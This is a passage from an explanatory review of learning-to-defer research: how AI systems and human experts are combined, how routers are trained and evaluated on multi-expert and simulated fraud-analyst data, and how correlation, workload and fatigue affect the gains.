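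This contradicts Steyvers and colleagues' formula, under which combining two equally accurate sources always helps unless they are perfectly correlated. The two models define correlation differently, but that can't explain the conflict, because in both models the errors of two equally accurate sources coincide completely only if their underlying evidence does. Guo and colleagues' formula for the threshold, which they describe as exact only for accuracies near 50%, also gives an impossible result for two sources that are each 80% accurate. It puts the threshold at 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

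Their bounds on the gain from combining sources have a similar problem. The bounds depend on how much the sources differ in sensitivity, meaning how well their evidence separates yes from no. If one source is right 95% of the time and the other about 87%, the lower bound is a gain of 20 percentage points, but the better source can improve by at most five.

The threshold and bounds are therefore unsafe for deciding whether to combine two sources, but Guo and colleagues' data support a looser version of the claim. Among 4,000 pairings of people and AIs on Steyvers and colleagues' photographs, those below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

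### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who receives advice has to judge how much of it is new. Suppose a doctor and an AI both estimate how long a patient will stay in hospital, and both rely on the same blood test. If the doctor takes the AI's similar estimate as independent confirmation, the doctor counts the blood test twice. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI who each see some of the facts in a common pool and base an estimate on them. The overlap is the share of the AI's facts that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each estimate is, and their only mistake is to treat the two as independent. Seeing the AI's estimate still helps if the overlap is below one half, but above that, a weak AI makes the person less accurate.

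Suppose the doctor has ten facts about the patient, and general knowledge about such patients is worth another ten. Two-thirds of the AI's facts are ones the doctor already has. The model then gives these average squared errors, scaled so that the doctor's error without the AI is 100:

| Facts the AI has | Facts the doctor shares | AI alone | Doctor who ignores the overlap | Doctor who allows for it |
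|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 154 | 102 | 98 |
| 9 | 6 | 105 | 98 | 92 |
| 12 | 8 | 91 | 94 | 88 |

The weakest AI makes the first doctor's estimates slightly worse. With nine facts, the AI and the doctor together do better than either alone. With 12, the hospital would get better estimates by using the AI without this doctor. If the overlap were above three-quarters, the two together would never beat both the doctor alone and the AI alone.

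A doctor who accounts for the overlap benefits in every row. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because that doctor knows how the two estimates are related. Amin and colleagues conclude that, as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a person who neglects correlation. Their conclusion assumes that the overlap stays the same and that people don't learn to correct for it.

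In the model, it also matters which doctor the AI advises. Suppose a second doctor also has ten facts, but shares only one of the weakest AI's three. This doctor is as accurate alone as the first and makes the same mistake about independence. Yet the AI's advice lowers the second doctor's error from 100 to about 95 and raises the first doctor's to 102. A hospital that compared only their unaided accuracy would see no reason to prefer either doctor.

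Handing the case over without showing the AI's estimate avoids double counting, but the doctor then loses whatever the AI knows that is new.

### When several people are involved

With three or more sources, an organisation also has to decide whose views to combine first. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, represents each procedure for combining them as a tree. Two estimates merge at every branching point, and the result passes on to the next.

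Suppose an expert predicts a hospital stay of 4 days, an assistant predicts 6 and an AI predicts 10, and each step takes a simple average. If the expert and assistant combine their estimates first, they get 5 days, and averaging that with the AI's estimate gives 7.5. If the assistant and the AI combine theirs first, they get 8 days, and averaging that with the expert's estimate gives 6. The estimate added last gets half the weight, so the AI's estimate has a weight of one half in the first procedure and one quarter in the second.

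Ferrario proves that changing the weights can always offset this kind of regrouping when each step is a weighted average. The second procedure gives 7.5 days if the assistant gets one-third of the weight and the AI two-thirds in the first step, and the expert gets one-quarter in the last. An organisation that can set the weights therefore doesn't need to worry about the grouping. If it lets people split the difference at each step, the grouping determines the weights without anyone having chosen them.

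The theory keeps the sources in a fixed left-to-right order and treats their estimates as given, so it doesn't cover people who change their minds after seeing someone else's answer. Correlation neglect could be a particular danger for such people. An expert who has already seen the AI's estimate, and doesn't realise that the assistant's figure includes it, may count that estimate twice.

Ferrario also proves that some procedures can never achieve complementarity, but he measures them against an oracle that always picks the best existing answer. A procedure that only picks among existing answers can't beat that oracle. Averaging probabilities in a yes-or-no task can't either, because the average is never closer to the truth than the closest individual probability. Both procedures can still beat the better single source, which is the usual standard.

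Pooling answers can sometimes work better than any choice between them. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered by itself, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance, which could justify a treatment that neither flag would justify alone. But if they always flag the same people, the chance stays at 6.5%.

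### What has to be measured

Theory can show how much a given amount of shared error reduces the benefit of combining a doctor with an AI. How much error a particular doctor and AI share can't be worked out from theory or from their average accuracies. Measuring it requires cases that both have answered and for which the right answer is known.

A modest number of such cases may be enough to estimate the possible gain roughly. On 100 cases, two sources that are each 80% accurate will both be wrong on about four if their errors are independent, and on about 12 if their error correlation is 0.5. Learning which cases to give to whom takes much more data. If only 20 of the 100 cases are of one type, an estimate of someone's accuracy on that type has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Many of the differences between colleagues that a router would need to detect are smaller than that.

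## Learning from past decisions whom to consult

A router has to estimate everyone's conditional accuracy from past cases. A useful past case includes the information available at the time, the right answer, and at least one person's decision. For example, to judge how well an analyst handles applicants with almost no credit history, a bank needs applications from such people that the analyst reviewed and that are now known to have been honest or fraudulent.

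### How much evidence a comparison takes

Suppose two analysts are right on 80% and 85% of one type of application. The standard formula for comparing two proportions shows how many cases each has to review before a statistical test is likely to tell them apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900.

The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two equally good analysts, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. With nine analysts and ten types of application, the bank would need about 81,000 reviews with known answers.

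Bigger differences in accuracy take far fewer cases to detect. The two moderators in the earlier example were right on 65% and 90% of political jokes, so about 40 jokes each would be enough to tell which is more accurate. Fewer cases are also needed if both people judge the same ones, because hard cases then lower both records together. If the two analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 450 shared applications are enough.

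A router can act on weaker evidence than a statistical test requires. After 100 cases each, the better analyst will have the better record about four times in five, and choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy by only five percentage points. Small samples are riskier when there are many people to choose from. If nine analysts are each right 80% of the time, the best record among them after 20 cases each will average about 92%. A router that treated this record as the analyst's true accuracy would send them cases that an AI with 88% accuracy could handle better.

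Learning algorithms reduce the burden by drawing on a person's decisions in similar cases, instead of estimating each type of case separately.

### Treating each expert as an extra label

The standard method trains one model to score every possible answer and every expert. On a platform with two moderators and two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", the model produces four scores for each post. If a label scores highest, the AI gives that answer, and if a moderator scores highest, the AI sends the post to that moderator.

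*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* derives a surrogate loss for this model in two steps. The first step rewrites the error count. Leaving fees aside, the count for a past case is the same, up to a constant, as adding one penalty if the right label doesn't have the highest score, and another for each expert who was right but doesn't have the highest score. The second step replaces each penalty with a smooth function ℓ of the scores:

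surrogate loss = ℓ(right label) + the sum of ℓ(expert j) over all experts j who were right.

Suppose that a past post was harmful, and that moderator A called it harmful and moderator B called it harmless. Training on this post raises the scores of "harmful" and A relative to those of "harmless" and B. If an expert charges a fee, their term gets less weight.

Verma and colleagues used two versions of ℓ. The softmax version converts all the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and ℓ is minus the logarithm of an option's share. If "harmful" has a share of 0.4 and A has 0.3, the loss for this post is −log 0.4 − log 0.3, or about 2.1. The loss falls as these two shares grow. The one-versus-all version converts each score separately into the probability of a "yes" to one question, such as "Is this post harmful?" or "Will moderator A be right?", so these probabilities don't have to add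 up to one.

### What consistency promises

Both versions are consistent, which means that minimising the loss would produce the best routing rule if developers had unlimited data and a model that could represent any pattern. In practice they have neither, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that consistency ignores which family of models a developer actually uses. They therefore consider a second guarantee, that minimising the loss will find a router that makes no errors whenever the family contains one. They report that the earlier multi-expert losses lack this guarantee, and they construct a family of losses that has it. They also prove consistency for one of these losses, which equals one minus the total share that the model gives to the right label and to the experts who were right.

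Despite these guarantees, that loss didn't work well in practice. Montreuil and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with simulated experts whose skills largely duplicated one another. The resulting system classified 70.3% of photographs correctly, compared with about 91% for a classifier working alone. In another test, on classifying types of forest, the system deferred every case. Montreuil and colleagues note that the loss depends only on the combined share of all the right options, so a single case provides no reason to prefer one correct expert to another. The training signal also becomes very weak when the combined share is small, which is when the model most needs correcting.

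### Training the router afterwards

The methods above train the AI and the router jointly. Developers can instead use staged training, in which the router treats the finished AI as one more expert. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) give practical reasons for this in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*: good models often exist already, retraining them can cost too much, and their owners may release a finished model but not the private data behind it. With staged training, adding experts also can't make the AI itself less accurate.

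A separately trained router can still overlook specialists. If one expert is the best choice for most past cases, the router can do fairly well by always choosing that expert. Suppose a specialist is the best choice for only 2% of cases but is 30 points more accurate on them than anyone else. Never consulting the specialist lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the router gets little training signal for learning when to consult them.

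Cortes and colleagues' remedy, MILD, turns each past case into a set of case-and-expert pairs, with more weight on experts who did well at low cost. It then trains the router to score the right expert higher by a margin that can differ between experts. Cortes and colleagues report that MILD outperformed an earlier method on four sets of images and a test of general knowledge. In the knowledge test, the experts were language models of different sizes, and the earlier method relied too much on the expensive ones. All the experts in their framework are fixed, already trained models, so these results don't show how well MILD would find a rare human specialist whose answers vary.

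### Why more experts can make the system worse

*Principled Approaches* includes a warning for anyone who trains the AI and the router together. For the softmax loss, it proves that the system's excess error is at most

√2 × (number of experts + 1) × √(excess surrogate loss).

For the same excess surrogate loss, this limit is five times as high with nine experts as with one. Liu and colleagues found that a larger pool can lead to more errors, though the looser limit alone doesn't prove this. They trace the problem to how the softmax loss divides up its shares.

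Consider all the past cases that look the same to the model. Let η_y be the fraction of them for which y is the right label, and a_j the fraction that expert j got right. Averaged over these cases, the loss gives label y a weight of η_y and expert j a weight of a_j. The label weights add up to one, because each case has exactly one right label. The expert weights add up to a_1 + … + a_J, which can be as large as the number of experts, J. Softmax shares have to add up to one, and the loss is lowest when each share is proportional to its weight. The model therefore learns

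share of label y = η_y / (1 + a_1 + … + a_J).

Suppose the most likely label for a photograph has a probability of 0.6 and the second most likely 0.2, so the gap between them is 0.4. Suppose also that three experts are each right on 80% of such photographs. The divisor is then 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, which reduces the labels' shares to about 0.18 and 0.06 and the gap to 0.12. With twenty such experts, the divisor is 17 and the gap is about 0.02.

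The most likely label still has the largest share, so the method remains consistent. With limited data, the shares are estimates, and an error too small to reverse a gap of 0.40 could easily reverse one of 0.12. When this happens, the AI gives the wrong label on cases it keeps.

In a second effect that Montreuil and colleagues identify, a past case influences training more when more experts got it right. If six of eight experts were right, the case adds seven terms to the loss, one for the right label and one for each of those six experts. It therefore influences training about seven times as much as it would if the AI were learning alone. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on the cases where the choice of decision-maker matters least.

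Liu and colleagues tested the problem on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes 120 breeds of dog. They simulated experts who each specialised in five breeds. According to their description of the set-up, an expert was right on 88% of photographs of those breeds and 75% of photographs of other dogs, and guessed at random on everything else. (A caption gives 85% for the specialist breeds.) No two experts had the same specialities, so a perfect router would have done better with every addition. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the whole system got wrong, including two versions of their remedy, PiCCE:

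| Training method | 4 experts | 12 experts | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 42.7% | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| One-versus-all | 45.8% | 57.7% | 66.6% |
| PiCCE with softmax | 42.1% | 41.5% | 41.3% |
| PiCCE with one-versus-all | 42.4% | 42.5% | 42.3% |

With the standard methods, the AI answered between 84% and 89% of the photographs itself, so a weaker classifier hurt overall performance a lot. The divisor can't explain why the one-versus-all version deteriorated most, because that version's probabilities don't have to add up to a fixed total. A more likely reason is that one network produces all the scores, and training it to predict twenty experts interferes with learning to recognise the photographs.

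The effect also appeared with real people, though it was smaller. Eight professional annotators had each labelled every image in a set of microscope images of collagen fibres. With the softmax method, the system's error rate rose from 15.2% with two annotators to 16.7% with all eight. The system also passed 56% of the images to annotators instead of 39%, which took more staff time. With PiCCE and all eight annotators, the error rate was 13.4% and the system passed 39% of the images to them.

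The test set contained 1,543 images, so the difference between 16.7% and 13.4% is about 52 images. Liu and colleagues averaged results over three training runs but always added the annotators in the same order, so part of the pattern could depend on which annotators joined last.

Another test used images of colon tissue, with answers from two real pathologists and up to six simulated ones. Going from two experts to eight raised the softmax method's error rate from 1.3% to 3.4%. With PiCCE, the error rate rose less, from 1.2% to 2.0%.

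### Rewarding one expert per case

PiCCE stands for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". For each past case, the loss rewards the right label and at most one expert, the one with the highest current score among those who were right. If no expert was right, the loss rewards only the label.

The divisor is then one plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds two. If the three experts in the earlier example make independent errors, at least one of them is right 99.2% of the time. The gap between the two labels is therefore 0.40/1.992, or about 0.20, and adding more experts can't reduce it below 0.20.

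PiCCE must check which experts were right before choosing one to reward. Liu and colleagues first considered rewarding the expert with the highest score overall, provided that this expert was right. But if a tiny change in the scores moved the lead from an expert who was right to one who was wrong, the reward would vanish and the loss would jump. Training follows gradual changes in the loss, so it handles such jumps poorly. Because PiCCE chooses only among experts who were right, a change in the lead only moves the reward from one of them to another.

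Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE is consistent if the best expert for each case is also the one who, when added to any group of other experts, most raises the chance that someone in the group is right. This condition can fail. Suppose expert A is right on 80% of some type of case, and B is right on 75%, all of which A also gets right. C is right on only 40%, but these include every case that A misses. Adding A to B raises the chance that someone is right from 75% to 80%, while adding C raises it to at least 95%, so C is the more useful addition even though A is the best expert to ask. Liu and colleagues note that PiCCE may still work in such cases, but their proof doesn't cover them.

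Montreuil and colleagues object that PiCCE can suppress good experts. Because softmax shares add up to one, rewarding one correct expert lowers the scores of all the others, including those who were also right. When several experts get a case right, the one who started slightly ahead is rewarded, so their lead grows. A specialist who is seldom asked may never catch up.

### Separate estimates for the AI and each expert

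Montreuil and colleagues' alternative stops labels and experts from competing for shares of one total. One part of the model, called a head, gives the labels probabilities that add up to one. Each expert has a separate head, which estimates the probability that this expert will be right. In the earlier example, the labels ideally keep their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 however many experts join, and each expert gets 0.8. The router compares the highest label probability with the highest expert probability. The loss for one past case is

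−log p_y − (λ/J) × the sum over all experts of [t_j log u_j + (1 − t_j) log(1 − u_j)].

Here p_y is the probability given to the right label, and u_j is the estimated probability that expert j is right. t_j is 1 if expert j was right and 0 if not, and λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting whether the experts are right. A correct answer from expert j always pushes u_j up, regardless of which other experts were right.

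To test whether this protects rare specialists, Montreuil and colleagues built an artificial task with one. On cases where more than one expert was right, their router chose the specialist with a probability of 0.994, while the router trained with PiCCE never did. They designed the task to expose the weakness they had predicted. The result covers only cases where either choice would have been correct, so it doesn't measure how many errors the specialist would have prevented. In Liu and colleagues' test with dog specialists, PiCCE's error rate stayed roughly level or fell as more of them joined, so any suppression of specialists there was not severe enough to make the larger pool perform worse.

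On CIFAR-10 with between 8 and 32 largely interchangeable experts, the separate-heads system was right on about 92% of photographs, compared with about 91% for a classifier alone and 86% for PiCCE. Liu and colleagues had compared PiCCE mainly with the losses it was meant to fix, which is a less demanding test than comparing it with a classifier alone.

Montreuil and colleagues also used real annotators' labels for CIFAR-10 photographs. With 5, 10 and 20 annotators, their system was the most accurate of those they compared. On the forest data, with five other models as experts, it reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But the system's own classifier scored 94.1%, so deferring appears to have reduced the system's accuracy.

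It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from separating the heads. The one-versus-all loss also estimates each expert separately, yet it performed worse as experts were added in both groups' tests. Unlike the separate-heads loss, it estimates each label separately too, so two labels can both have a probability above 0.5 during training, which makes them hard to compare with the experts. The separate-heads loss also divides by J, which stops the total weight on experts from growing with the pool. Changing one of these features at a time would show which matters more.

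### Few records and unfamiliar colleagues

Joint training normally needs every expert's answer to every case, but DeCCaF, a method that Alves and colleagues tested on simulated fraud analysts, can learn from records with only one analyst's decision per application. The separate-heads loss might also work with such records if developers left out the terms for analysts who didn't see a case, though Montreuil and colleagues leave missing answers to later research. With either method, the bank has to consider how it assigned the cases, because senior analysts will look less accurate than they are if they got the most difficult applications for reasons the records don't show.

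A new colleague has no record of past decisions. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train a model to predict, from a few examples of a person's work, whether that person will label another image correctly. Each example consists of an image, the correct label and the label the person chose. The model condenses these examples into a list of numbers that describes the person's strengths, and uses the list to make its prediction.

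Since the model learns from many people at once, it can use typical patterns of skill to interpret a newcomer's first few decisions. During training it also makes predictions about images the person never labelled. If it is at least 95% confident in a prediction, it learns to make the same prediction for a distorted copy of the image. Ramgolam and colleagues then use the model to generate the labels each person would probably have given to all the other images. A router trained on these artificial labels decides whether to pass an image to whoever is on duty.

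They tested the method with ten simulated experts, five of whom took no part in the first stage of training. Each expert was always right on eight of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and always wrong on the other two. With 100 labels from each expert, the system was right on about 89% of images, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and about 82% for the experts alone. A router that treated all the experts alike reached 85.8%, so most of the gain came from deferring to experts at all, and adapting to individual experts added about three points.

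Adapting mattered more when the experts were weaker. When each expert knew only five of the ten classes, the adaptive routers gained more than four points over the classifier alone, while the router that treated all experts alike lost 3.8. When each expert knew only two classes, every router did worse than the classifier, but the adaptive routers lost between 0.9 and 3.6 points while the non-adaptive router lost 11.8.

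Ramgolam and colleagues report that 50 labels per expert were enough to nearly match their results with complete records. Their task was far easier than the one behind the figure of 900 cases, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. When an expert is always right on some classes and always wrong on others, a few examples of each class are enough to show the pattern. That is too few to distinguish two people who are right on 80% and 85% of a class. Ramgolam and colleagues also warn that their method needs clean starting examples, in which a person is consistently right or consistently wrong about each kind of image. Someone who is right on 80% of some kind of image doesn't meet this requirement.

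### Learning while the work goes on

So far, the router has learned from a finished set of records. Once it is in use, it often receives feedback only on whether the person it consulted was right, not on what anyone else would have said, so it can overlook a good analyst. Suppose one analyst has a long record of being right 80% of the time, and a new analyst is right 85% of the time. The newcomer has a 48% chance of making at least one mistake in the first four cases, which would put their record at 75% or lower. A router that always chose the person with the best record would then stop consulting the newcomer and never collect the data needed to correct its error.

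One solution is to make some choices at random. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that usually picks the option with the highest score but sometimes picks at random from all the available ones. To make up for rarely consulting some experts, the router gives more weight to results from choices it was unlikely to make. If it had a 5% chance of choosing an expert, the result counts 20 times. The method allows for experts joining or leaving and for changes in their accuracy.

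Dang and colleagues compare the router with the best fixed rule of the same kind, chosen with hindsight. Under several assumptions about the model, they prove that the router's expected total shortfall against that rule over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). The average shortfall per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since halving the guaranteed average takes eight times as many cases. Under a much stronger condition, in which one option stands out clearly on every case, the total grows no faster than √T once T is large, and halving the guaranteed average takes four times as many cases.

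They tested a variant of the method on 100,000 news stories in four categories. The router's accuracy rose during the test, even though the three simulated experts changed both their specialities and their availability. The router made half of its first 400 choices at random, but only about 3% by the end, for a total of roughly 6,100 random choices. In some of these, it picked a random label for the story instead of a random expert. Such errors do little harm in sorting news, but a hospital could hardly give patients random diagnoses, so it would have to restrict the random choices to doctors qualified to take the case.

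*A Query Is Not a Commitment* deals with a related difficulty in predicting numbers. A doctor who always overestimates hospital stays by two days could be more useful than a colleague whose errors are smaller but unpredictable, because subtracting two days makes the first doctor's estimates exact. The router in this method learns to correct each expert's answers while also learning whom to ask. Early results can make an expert look worse than they are, because the router hasn't finished learning the correction.

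The method therefore favours asking an expert as long as their corrected answers could still be good enough to justify the fee. On four data streams, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

### Measured skill and declared skill

An organisation could avoid the learning problem by asking people what they are good at. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can look up people who might help. Each person has a "Human Card" listing their name, role, contact details, current availability and tags for their areas of expertise. An agent asks for help when its confidence in the next step is too low, when it is about to do something irreversible, or when it has used up its allowed steps.

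Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated fault in an online checkout service. An agent searches the registry for an available person tagged "kubernetes", a system for running software on many computers. It finds an engineer called Bob, asks him which of two files to change, and later asks his permission to restart the service. The example shows how an agent can reach a person, but it doesn't test how well the registry chooses between people, because Bob is the only candidate described.

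The card has no field for how often someone has been right. If two moderators both list political jokes among their skills, an agent can't tell from the registry that one judges 90% of them correctly and the other 65%. But declared skills are available on a person's first day, and a card can also record who has the authority to approve a restart, which an accuracy record can't establish. An organisation could use declared skills to decide whom to try first, and rely more on measured accuracy as it checks more of each person's decisions.

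## Simulated teams: workload limits, unequal error costs and changing staff

Testing a router requires more complete records than training one. A bank can train a router on past applications even if only one analyst reviewed each one. But to find out whether the router chooses well, researchers need to know what every analyst would have decided, because the router could have picked any of them. In 2023, Alves and colleagues knew of only two public datasets of real decisions that suited this purpose, and both were small. One contained the 4,374 chest X-rays that Hemmer and colleagues used. The other contained 1,471 tweets that 170 online workers had checked for hate speech, about 87 per worker.

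Many researchers use simulated experts, programs that stand in for people and make errors in a chosen pattern. Researchers can generate every expert's answer to a million cases, then remove half the team or change the cost of an error and rerun the test.

### How to build a simulated expert

The simplest simulated experts know some types of case and guess at the rest. Mozannar and Sontag used one that was always right on some classes of photographs and answered at random on the others. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) still uses this design, assigning to each class one expert who is always right on that class and guesses on every other. Liu and colleagues' dog specialists are a milder version. With experts like these, a router that can recognise the type of case has nearly all the information it needs to predict who will be right.

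Madras and colleagues instead trained a second model to simulate the person and gave it information that the first model lacked. Alves and colleagues object that two models built by the same method from mostly the same data may agree more often than a person and a model would.

Their own fraud analysts, which they built at the software company Feedzai, make errors that depend on the details of each application:

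Pr(rejects an honest application) = σ(b₀ − αs)

Pr(accepts a fraudulent application) = σ(b₁ + αs)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The number s measures how far the analyst leans towards accepting this application. It is a weighted sum of the application's features and the AI's fraud score, with different weights for each analyst. The constants b₀ and b₁ set the basic error rates, and α sets how strongly errors depend on the case.

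Suppose b₀ and b₁ are both −1 and α is 4. On applications where s is 0.25, the analyst wrongly rejects 12% of honest applicants and accepts 50% of fraudsters. Where s is −0.25, the two rates swap. Two analysts can lean in different directions on the same application, and a router can use that difference to choose between them. It can't predict any single answer with certainty, because the program draws each answer at random.

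### When one error costs more than another

In their main cost setting, Alves and colleagues set the cost of rejecting an honest applicant at 0.057 times the cost of accepting a fraudster, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 17.5 wrongful rejections. If a missed fraud has a cost of 1 and the chance of fraud is p, accepting an application has an expected cost of p and rejecting it has an expected cost of 0.057 × (1 − p). The bank should therefore reject an application when p is above about 5.4%.

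Unequal error costs also affect whom to ask. Suppose analyst C wrongly rejects 30% of honest applicants and misses 5% of frauds, while analyst D wrongly rejects 10% and misses 20%. On applications with a 10% chance of fraud, D is right 89% of the time and C 72.5%. But errors on 100 such applications cost the bank as much as 2.5 missed frauds if D reviews them and 2.0 if C does. The bank should send C every application with more than about a 7% chance of fraud, even though D makes fewer mistakes on most of them.

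### Planning a batch of cases together

When people have limited time, a router that handles cases one by one can use up an expert where someone else would have done nearly as well. Suppose experts A and B can each take one of two cases, with these chances of being right:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Expert B | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A router that makes the best match first gives case 1 to A, which leaves case 2 for B. The expected number of correct answers is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Planning both assignments together gives case 2 to A and case 1 to B, which raises the expected number to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. This works better because A is only slightly more accurate than B on case 1 but much more accurate on case 2.

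The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of cases, but Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best long-run plan has a simple form. It works like the best routing rule, but instead of a fee it subtracts a penalty for each expert's scarce time, which is used only in the calculation. In the example, a penalty of 0.10 on A's time is enough. A then scores 0.85 on case 1, below B's 0.90, and 0.80 on case 2, above B's 0.60, so case 1 goes to B and case 2 goes to A.

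The right penalties for experts' workloads aren't known in advance, so Wu and colleagues' router estimates them with a running tally for each person. If an expert should get 10% of cases, the tally rises by 0.9 when the expert gets a case and falls by 0.1, though never below zero, when someone else does. The router subtracts a multiple of the tally from the expert's estimated accuracy. With a multiple of 0.1, an expert with a tally of zero who takes a case has a penalty of nine percentage points on the next one, and the penalty is gone after nine cases have gone to others. Everyone continues to get some work, so the router also keeps collecting data on everyone.

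The tally controls workloads only over the long run. Alves and colleagues point out that work balanced over a month can still be unbalanced on a given day, and they set a separate limit for every analyst in every batch.

### FiFAR: fifty simulated analysts

The FiFAR dataset contains a million artificial bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones, and 50 simulated analysts of four types. Standard analysts rely on the AI's score and, on average, about twelve other features. Unfair analysts are more likely to reject honest older customers. Model-agreeing analysts follow the AI's score closely, and sparse analysts consider fewer features. All four groups have similar overall error rates.

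Alves and colleagues compared three ways of assigning the applications that the AI passed to human analysts. One assigned them at random. The other two used a model of each analyst's errors, one to choose the best match for each case in turn and the other to plan the whole batch at once. With a mixed team, random assignment had the lowest cost in all 16 settings, between 746 and 768. The cost was between 765 and 789 for batch planning, between 773 and 790 for case-by-case matching, and 918 for the AI alone.

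This is probably because the training data contained few frauds, which made it hard to estimate who would catch them. Planning can magnify such errors because it searches many possible assignments and tends to pick those with over-optimistic estimates.

Batch planning beat random assignment by up to 5% when the team consisted only of unfair, sparse or model-agreeing analysts. Alves and colleagues suggest that these analysts are easier to predict because their errors depend mainly on one feature or on only a few. Batch planning was especially valuable with the model-agreeing team. When that team could take half of all applications, the error cost was about 784 with batch planning and at least 900 with case-by-case matching.

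When half of the mixed team was absent, the cost of batch planning rose by about 2% if the team could take half of the applications, and changed little if it could take a fifth.

Batch planning also treated age groups slightly more equally. Under random assignment, the wrongful rejection rate for the better-treated age group was about 0.3 times the rate for the other group. Batch planning raised this ratio to between 0.32 and 0.37.

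### DeCCaF: nine analysts and one decision per case

Alves and colleagues later obtained better results with DeCCaF, which has three parts. A classifier estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. A second model estimates the chance that a particular analyst will judge it correctly. It covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so when an analyst has few records, it can draw on habits that analysts share. A solver, which searches for the best combination of choices within fixed limits, then assigns a whole batch of applications. The bank sets each analyst's limit only at this last step, so it doesn't need to retrain the models when someone takes a day off.

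DeCCaF accounts for unequal error costs by giving past frauds more weight in training than honest applications. But the solver then adds up the resulting scores with equal weight for every application, even though the same improvement in score saves more on a suspicious one. In the main cost setting, a ten-point improvement saves about 4.5 times as much on an application with a 30% chance of fraud as on one with a 2% chance. The batch planner in the FiFAR tests avoided this problem by minimising predicted costs directly.

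An initial model flagged suspicious applications for review. Alves and colleagues set it to flag either 5% or 15% of honest applications by mistake, and combined each setting with three cost ratios. Each of the six scenarios had its own team of nine analysts. The training records contained about 2,900 decisions per analyst, and only one analyst decided each application. The AI and the nine analysts each had to handle roughly a tenth of the test cases.

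The comparison methods were rejecting every flagged application, leaving every decision to the AI, assigning cases at random, and Verma and colleagues' one-versus-all method. In this version, one-versus-all has a separate model for each analyst and moves to the next-best analyst when the best one is full. The table shows costs per 100 applications, measured in missed frauds:

| Honest applications flagged | Wrongful rejections as bad as one missed fraud | Reject all | AI alone | Random | One-versus-all | DeCCaF |
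|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. In the table, DeCCaF's costs were 6% to 15% lower than those of one-versus-all and 1% to 19% lower than those of random assignment. In the first scenario, it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 test runs, which is inconclusive. In each of the other five scenarios, it beat both methods in at least 19 of 25 runs.

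Some of DeCCaF's gain may depend little on how well it models the analysts. In the two scenarios where wrongful rejections cost least, its model was worse than chance at telling the analysts' correct decisions from their errors. Yet DeCCaF had its largest lead over one-versus-all in one of these scenarios. That lead probably came from choosing which applications to leave to the AI, or from assigning the batch as a whole. Alves and colleagues credit the shared model of the team, but DeCCaF also assigns cases jointly and one-versus-all doesn't, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

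They also warn that giving the best analyst the hardest cases could hurt that analyst's performance reviews. They suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would make comparisons fairer and provide fresh training data.

### Fatigue

The simulated fraud analysts do not get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates people whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as they take more cases. One example expert starts a session at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. Each case a person takes affects their accuracy on later ones, so the router has to save their most accurate period for cases where the AI is weak.

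Zhang and colleagues' router tracks how many cases the person has already taken, and it outperformed methods that treat accuracy as constant, so tracking workload helps if fatigue follows the simulated curve. But the simulated person has no specialities, gets as tired from an easy case as from a hard one, and doesn't recover until the next session.

### Queues for human attention

When cases wait in a queue, the best person to ask can change from one minute to the next. Suppose A is right on 95% of a type of case and B on 88%, and each case ahead in the queue counts as 0.02 errors. If three cases are waiting for A and none for B, A is still the better choice, because 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89, which is above B's 0.88. If four are waiting, A's value drops to 0.87 and the case should go to B. An AI that is right 90% of the time and answers immediately would be better than either person in both situations.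 A full calculation would also count the delay to later cases.

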